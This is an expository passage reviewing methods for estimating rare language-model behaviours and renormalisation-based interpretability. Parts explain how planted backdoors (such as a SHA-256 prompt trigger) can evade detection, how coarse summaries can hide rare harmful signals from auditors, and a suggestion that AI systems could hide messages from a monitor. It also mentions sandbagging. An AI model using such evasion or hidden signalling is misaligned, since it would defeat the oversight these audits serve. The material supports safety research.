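- **Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD)** records the activation vector just before the model computes its output scores. It rescales the activation space so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and finds the shortest vector that would produce the target. It then splits every recorded vector into a part along this direction and a remainder, and combines each part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that produce the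 target.

QLD helps most when the target requires two unusual things together. Suppose the part along the chosen direction and the remainder must each take a value that occurs on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the target has a probability of 10⁻⁸. A sample of 65,536 inputs contains about 6.5 examples of each but almost certainly none with both, while the artificial vectors include about 43 with both. But QLD can't produce a value that never occurs in the sample. The unit that fires on one input in 100,000 would not fire at all in about half of all samples of this size, and none of the artificial vectors would then include its effect.

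The table shows the average loss for each method, where lower is better. The loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q. It is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
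| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best overall. Wu and Hilton think MHIS overtook ITGIS in larger models because larger models depend more on interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores. QLD improved with many more samples, but its loss levelled off above that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that QLD's main weakness is its assumption that the two parts of each vector are independent, since more data would have corrected the other likely source of error.

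They still prefer to develop activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find an input that produces the behaviour. Suppose a model computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the bits as random gives a good estimate of that output's probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶ or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate also amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them. Extrapolation could offer a new way to reduce such behaviour.

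### How the choice of loss changes the ranking

Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which makes this loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They repeated the tests on the same models with a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and QLD's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens.

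They also tested a new method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It draws many activation vectors from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the target, makes varied copies of them and repeats with a stricter requirement. If a tenth of the vectors pass in each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The fitted distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and in tuning tests, versions that used a Gaussian typically had about five times the loss.

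When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat QLD in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Safety auditors might prefer QLD for this reason, although large overestimates would cause false alarms.

Even the reference probabilities are uncertain for events this rare. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ occurs about four times in 2³² runs, so its measured frequency has a typical error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu also warn that their method may count activation vectors that no text can produce.

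All these tests concern a single token in models with at most four layers, but a harmful answer or plan takes many tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe work closer to this case, in which Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues steer the model to make harmful answers more common and then correct for the change, which takes far fewer samples than waiting for them to occur.

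### Behaviour planted to avoid detection

Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, someone who controls how a model is made can plant some behaviours that no efficient test can find. So no efficient method can detect every harmful behaviour in every possible network. These results leave open whether ordinary training can produce undetectable behaviour, because the constructions depend on someone deliberately building a secret into the model.

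The Alignment Research Center's approach partly allows for this, because the explanation can use a record of how training produced the weights. Someone with that record might recognise a planted behaviour that is invisible in the finished model. An outside auditor who receives only the weights doesn't have this advantage.

An accurate estimate of a behaviour's probability may also give little protection against whoever planted it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the SHA-256 hash of its prompt equals a stored value. An estimate of 10⁻⁷⁷ is right for random prompts, and an auditor who finds the stored value still can't work out the prompt. But an attacker who chose the prompt first and stored its hash can trigger the behaviour every time.

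## Renormalisation and bounds on discarded detail

Cumulant propagation drops higher-order terms at every layer, which works only if those terms are small. Physicists face a similar problem when they describe a magnet without following every atom. They use renormalisation to work out which details they can drop. They average over the finest details, rescale the result to compare it with the original, and repeat. Greenspan and colleagues want to adapt this method to neural networks to bound how much discarded detail can change a network's behaviour.

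### Block spins on a chain

In a simple model of a magnet, each atom has a spin that points up (+) or down (−). To coarse-grain a row of nine spins, divide it into blocks of three and give each block the spin of its majority:

+ + − | − − + | + + + becomes + − +

A second step turns these three block spins into a single +. On a flat grid, the blocks are small squares.

Neighbouring spins tend to align, and the coupling K measures how strongly. The probability of a pattern is proportional to a product with a factor of e^K for each pair of neighbours that agree and e^−K for each pair that disagree. After each step, physicists look for a new coupling K′ that describes the remaining spins.

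This calculation is easiest if they keep every second spin and average over the others. Suppose s₂ lies between s₁ and s₃. If s₁ and s₃ agree, the two possible values of s₂ contribute e^2K + e^−2K. If s₁ and s₃ disagree, they contribute 1 + 1 = 2. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would make agreement e^2K′ times as likely as disagreement, so

K′ = ½ ln[(e^2K + e^−2K)/2].

The remaining spins are two places apart. Rescaling means treating this distance as the new unit, which gives a chain like the original but with a different coupling.

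A weak magnetic field h also makes each spin slightly more likely to point up. By a similar calculation, each step multiplies h by about 1 + tanh 2K, which is close to 2 when the coupling is strong and equal to 1 when there is no coupling.

| Steps | Coupling K | Field h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.072 |

Physicists call a coupling relevant if it grows under this procedure, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. In the table, the field grows and K shrinks. Once K is practically zero, the field stops changing and is marginal. A chain with K = 0 and no field is a fixed point, meaning that further steps leave it unchanged. Its spins behave like independent coin tosses. Every chain with a finite K and no field approaches this fixed point. Physicists call it "universality" when systems that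 differ in their details have the same large-scale behaviour.

On a flat grid, each removed spin has four neighbours, and a single coupling between pairs can't reproduce the spin's effect on all four. Averaging therefore creates new couplings between more distant spins and among four spins at once. Greenspan and colleagues note that removing spins exactly from a flat grid produces long-range interactions. Deleting these interactions simplifies the model, but it then no longer preserves the observables exactly.

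When interactions are short-range, physicists can bound the influence of distant detail. In the chain with K = 1 and no field, the correlation between two spins r places apart is (tanh 1)^r, or about 0.76^r. It is about 0.07 at ten places and 0.004 at twenty.

### What a scheme takes in and returns

Greenspan and colleagues distinguish two ways to apply renormalisation to networks. One, the implicit scheme, is a theory of how a network itself discards detail during training or use. Their clearest example is a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. Heavy noise hides everything except the overall composition, and lighter noise leaves edges and textures visible, so the noise level acts as a scale.

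An explicit scheme is a tool that a researcher applies to a trained network. Clustering neurons, keeping the top principal components and choosing the size of an SAE's dictionary all count, because each sets a resolution. Feature splitting resembles what a physicist sees when examining a system at a finer resolution. The tool's resolution should match the finest scale at which the network has learned structured features.

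A scheme takes a set of features, a scale with a cutoff between coarse and fine, and one or more observables with an error budget. It returns a smaller set of features, ranked by their effect on the observables, and bounds on the influence of everything it discards. Greenspan and colleagues also want each coarse level to contain whatever matters from the finer levels. This requirement is similar to the closure conditions for Markov chains.

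Let c stand for the features that a scheme keeps, f for the detail it discards and O(c, f) for the observable. The target guarantee can be written as

|O(c, f) − O(c, f′)| ≤ ε

for all permitted values f and f′ of the discarded detail, with c held fixed. In the earlier example with units a and b, PCA keeps a and discards b, which has 1% of the variance. The next layer computes a + 20b, so changing b from −1 to 1 shifts the result by 40, and ε can't be less than 40. If the next layer computed a + 0.01b, an ε of 0.02 would be enough.

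### The strict and the probabilistic guarantee

The inequality above is the strict version. Greenspan and colleagues consider the probabilistic version more achievable. It would use the joint distribution of coarse and fine variables to bound the influence of the discarded detail.

If a scheme discards the 100 components from the earlier example, which each contribute +0.1 or −0.1, the strict bound on the change is 10. If the signs are independent and equally likely, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a change of 4 or more to about 1 in 1,500. A researcher who accepts that risk can use an ε of 4 instead of 10.

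The lower figure holds only while the signs stay independent. An attacker who finds an input that aligns them can still cause a change of 10. Greenspan and colleagues hope to show that even adversarial changes to the discarded detail would stay within a known tolerance. A probabilistic bound that assumes ordinary inputs can't support that claim. Compact proofs already give strict bounds on what an explanation leaves out, but only for very small transformers. Greenspan and colleagues also expect rigorous guarantees to hold first in toy models and under restricted conditions.

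### Networks have no built-in distance

Block-spin renormalisation combines neighbouring spins, but neurons within an ordinary layer have no neighbours. Reordering the neurons along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Tokens have positions in a text, but related words can be far apart. Rescaling is also a problem, because physicists base it on units of measurement and a network's numbers have none. Greenspan and colleagues say the principles for rescaling a network are unknown.

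They think a network's natural scale still has to be discovered, probably by combining several candidates. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier forum post on the approach, identifies at least three competing scales, namely the network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of the data. It discusses how these scales interact but leaves open whether an interaction at one scale stays weak as another scale changes.

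Even the direction from fine to coarse is open to dispute. An early outline of the programme described training as a flow from a coarse description to a finer one. Brill, who co-wrote the later agenda, asked whether the flow should run the other way, since a classifier reduces a detailed image to a simple label and discards noise. The reply was that both descriptions can be right. Training adds structure to a network, while successive layers can either discard detail or build up finer distinctions, depending on how scale is defined.

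Another commenter on the outline objected that some architectures, possibly including full attention, mix information from many scales by design. The researchers replied that a theory with long-range interactions is still possible and that there are several ways to measure closeness in a network. But such a theory lacks the rapid decay of influence with distance that gives the bound in the chain of spins, so it would need some other reason why discarded detail has little effect.

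### Small differences may not fade

One way to test whether small differences fade is to follow them through a network's layers, since each layer transforms the output of the one before. Greenspan and colleagues describe results on networks with random initial weights from *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022), a book by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. Some settings of the weights make different inputs indistinguishable in late layers, while others make small differences between inputs grow rapidly with depth. Engineers aim for the boundary between these settings so that information about the input reaches the output.

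If every layer multiplied a small difference by 0.9, about 0.5% of it would remain after 50 layers. If every layer multiplied it by 1.1, it would become about 117 times larger. At the boundary between shrinking and growing, where the factor is close to 1, it would stay roughly the same size. A network set up near this boundary to make it trainable therefore doesn't automatically suppress small details, although training may later make it insensitive to particular ones.

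Greenspan and colleagues say there is no fundamental reason why descriptions of neural networks should have fixed points. They may exist in idealised cases, such as infinitely wide networks. Without a fixed point, a researcher can still classify features by whether they grow or shrink over a few coarse-graining steps, but the classification is less clear and may not carry over to another network.

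Reaching a fixed point can also remove everything of interest, as it does in the chain that ends as coin tosses. Greenspan and colleagues expect something similar from coarse-graining a network indefinitely, so they would stop at the scale where they measure the observable, such as task performance.

Forum critics objected that many different fine-grained systems can have the same coarse description, so renormalisation doesn't help much in working backwards to the mechanism. The researchers answered that they want to map the possible descriptions of a network and don't need to reverse the procedure. This answer is adequate for predicting a chosen observable, but it is less reassuring to an auditor because a safe network and a dangerous one might share the same coarse description.

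The critics also doubted that a single sharp transition would mark the point where a model becomes dangerous. Large networks probably go through many transitions during training, and important changes may happen without a transition. The researchers replied that some transitions are still worth studying, such as the change from memorising examples to generalising.

### Dangers missing from the list of observables

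Whether a detail is relevant always depends on the observable. A bound on how much discarded detail changes next-token prediction doesn't limit that detail's effect on deception, unless someone shows that deception would also change next-token prediction by more than that bound.

Block averaging can hide a rare signal completely. Suppose many independent units each vary with a variance of 1 and also output 50 on one input in 100,000. Adding their outputs in blocks of four and dividing each sum by 2 keeps the variance the same, so the variance is marginal. Each step doubles the mean, so the mean is relevant. The third cumulant halves and the fourth falls to a quarter, so both are irrelevant.

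After five steps, each block contains 1,024 units and its distribution is almost Gaussian. An output of 50 from one unit adds only 50/32, or about 1.6, to the block's value, which is well within its ordinary variation. The summary is excellent for measuring the average activity of a large region but useless for detecting whether any unit reached 50.

Greenspan and colleagues expect many of their observables to be global or structural properties of a model, although their examples include probes for safety-relevant behaviour. A backdoor triggered by one prompt in a billion barely changes a global average. Researchers could add low-probability behaviour in general to the observables, but they would need to define it precisely enough to calculate a bound.

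One commenter on the early outline suggested that AI systems could send each other hidden messages. If a model has six equally valid coarse descriptions and a monitor reads only one, information could pass unnoticed through the other five. The researchers liked the idea of using several descriptions but doubted that anyone could list them all.

A reader of *Renormalization Redux* asked what renormalisation methods would reveal about a tiger if a researcher had only chemical measurements from every part of its body, in scrambled order. The methods might describe the tiger's overall temperature and energy use but miss the differences between its organs. The reader wanted to know whether the approach assumes that a trained network is uniform throughout.

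The reply was that the approach should go beyond uniform systems, as physicists have done with semiconductors. A physicist studying one spot in a crystal can model the nearest impurities individually and treat distant ones as statistical noise. Similarly, an interpretability researcher might describe a behaviour with a few specific circuits plus a background that represents all the others.

The reply also recommended modelling the difference between a network and its interpretation as approximately Gaussian, instead of reporting only the size of the error. A Gaussian model also captures correlations between errors, but it can make rare, large effects look practically impossible, as it did for the unit that outputs 50. Researchers would therefore have to model the circuits that matter for safety individually.

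### Couplings that shrink but still matter

Physicists call a coupling dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks at each step of renormalisation but setting it to zero still changes the large-scale behaviour. So shrinking alone doesn't make a coupling safe to discard.

The standard example is a magnet whose energy depends on its magnetisation m as

F(m) = −m² + um⁴.

The magnet settles where F is lowest, at a magnetisation of size 1/√(2u). This size is 1 when u is 0.5, 10 when u is 0.005, and 100 when u is 0.00005. At u = 0, F has no lowest point because it keeps falling as m grows. In a theoretical magnet with more than four dimensions, u shrinks under renormalisation, but a physicist who deleted it for that reason would lose the term that determines the size of the magnetisation.

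Greenspan and colleagues note that their approach could fail in an equivalent way in a network, where a feature might shrink under coarse-graining even though its fluctuations decisively affect large-scale behaviour. They present this as a risk to look for and give no example from a trained model. The hard feature that Lampinen, Chan and Hermann studied had little variance and controlled an output, but to call it dangerously irrelevant, a researcher would first have to specify a coarse-graining procedure and show that the feature shrinks under it.

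If discarding small components damages an observable, Greenspan and colleagues suggest three other explanations. The researcher may have coarse-grained along the wrong direction, set the cutoff at the wrong resolution or used a measure of relevance that doesn't match the computation. The damage alone doesn't show which of the four problems caused it, and it goes undetected if it affects only observables that nobody measured.

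### What experiments have tested

Greenspan and colleagues propose testing separation of scales directly by disturbing only the directions that a scheme classes as irrelevant, such as those with the smallest variance, and checking that the observables stay within the error budget. They don't run this test in their paper. The networks with an easy and a hard feature are already a counterexample for variance, since keeping only the two largest components reduced performance on the hard feature to chance. A scheme that passed the test with random disturbances might still fail with a deliberately chosen one.

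The related experiments that Greenspan and colleagues review measure other things:

- **Gaussian processes.** Howard and colleagues (2025) studied Gaussian processes, which very wide networks resemble in certain limits. They removed patterns that the model had too little data to learn and represented their effect by changing a single noise parameter. The method predicted how average error scales on many real data sets.
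- **Pruning by sensitivity.** Berman and colleagues (2023) discarded combinations of parameters whose changes barely affect a model's output distribution. This ranks detail by its effect instead of its variance. They demonstrated it on a toy autoencoder.
- **Handwritten digits.** Another method describes digit images by correlations and rebuilds images from them. Correlations among at most three quantities at a time were enough for a classifier to recognise the results.
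- **Diffusion models.** Sclocchi and colleagues (2024) added noise to images and had a model remove it. They predicted, and confirmed on real data, a critical amount of noise at which the chance of recovering the original class drops to zero.

The diffusion experiment comes closest to locating a scale in a trained model, because it identifies how much detail can be removed before one observable, the class, is lost. But it measures a probability over images, so a particular image may still lose its class below the critical noise level. The digit results may not extend far. *Renormalization Redux* warns that similar results on the same images are unlikely to scale to models that need richer learning, because simple Gaussian methods can classify these digits.

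The agenda also calls for a general tool that extracts descriptions at several scales from real models, and for a toy model that shows how features combine and depend on scale, as the small networks of Elhage and colleagues did for superposition.

In July 2026, Greenspan's organisation, Principles of Intelligence, announced an internal research division for this kind of work. According to its *Introducing PIRAMID*, one of the division's three teams works on learning theory, another builds interpretability tools, and the third creates synthetic data with a known hierarchy of features. The theory team still aims to find a suitable statistical definition of a feature, which a renormalisation scheme would need as an input. *Statistical Physics for Ambitious Interpretability*, a workshop report, mentions early results from a hierarchical SAE.

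The data team plans to turn its synthetic data into a public benchmark within a year. Researchers could then use it to check whether a tool recovers the features a model has learned, and at which scale. The tools team plans tests on practical problems, including backdoors and sandbagging (when a model deliberately performs below its ability). In these tests, a discarded detail could be what controls the behaviour.
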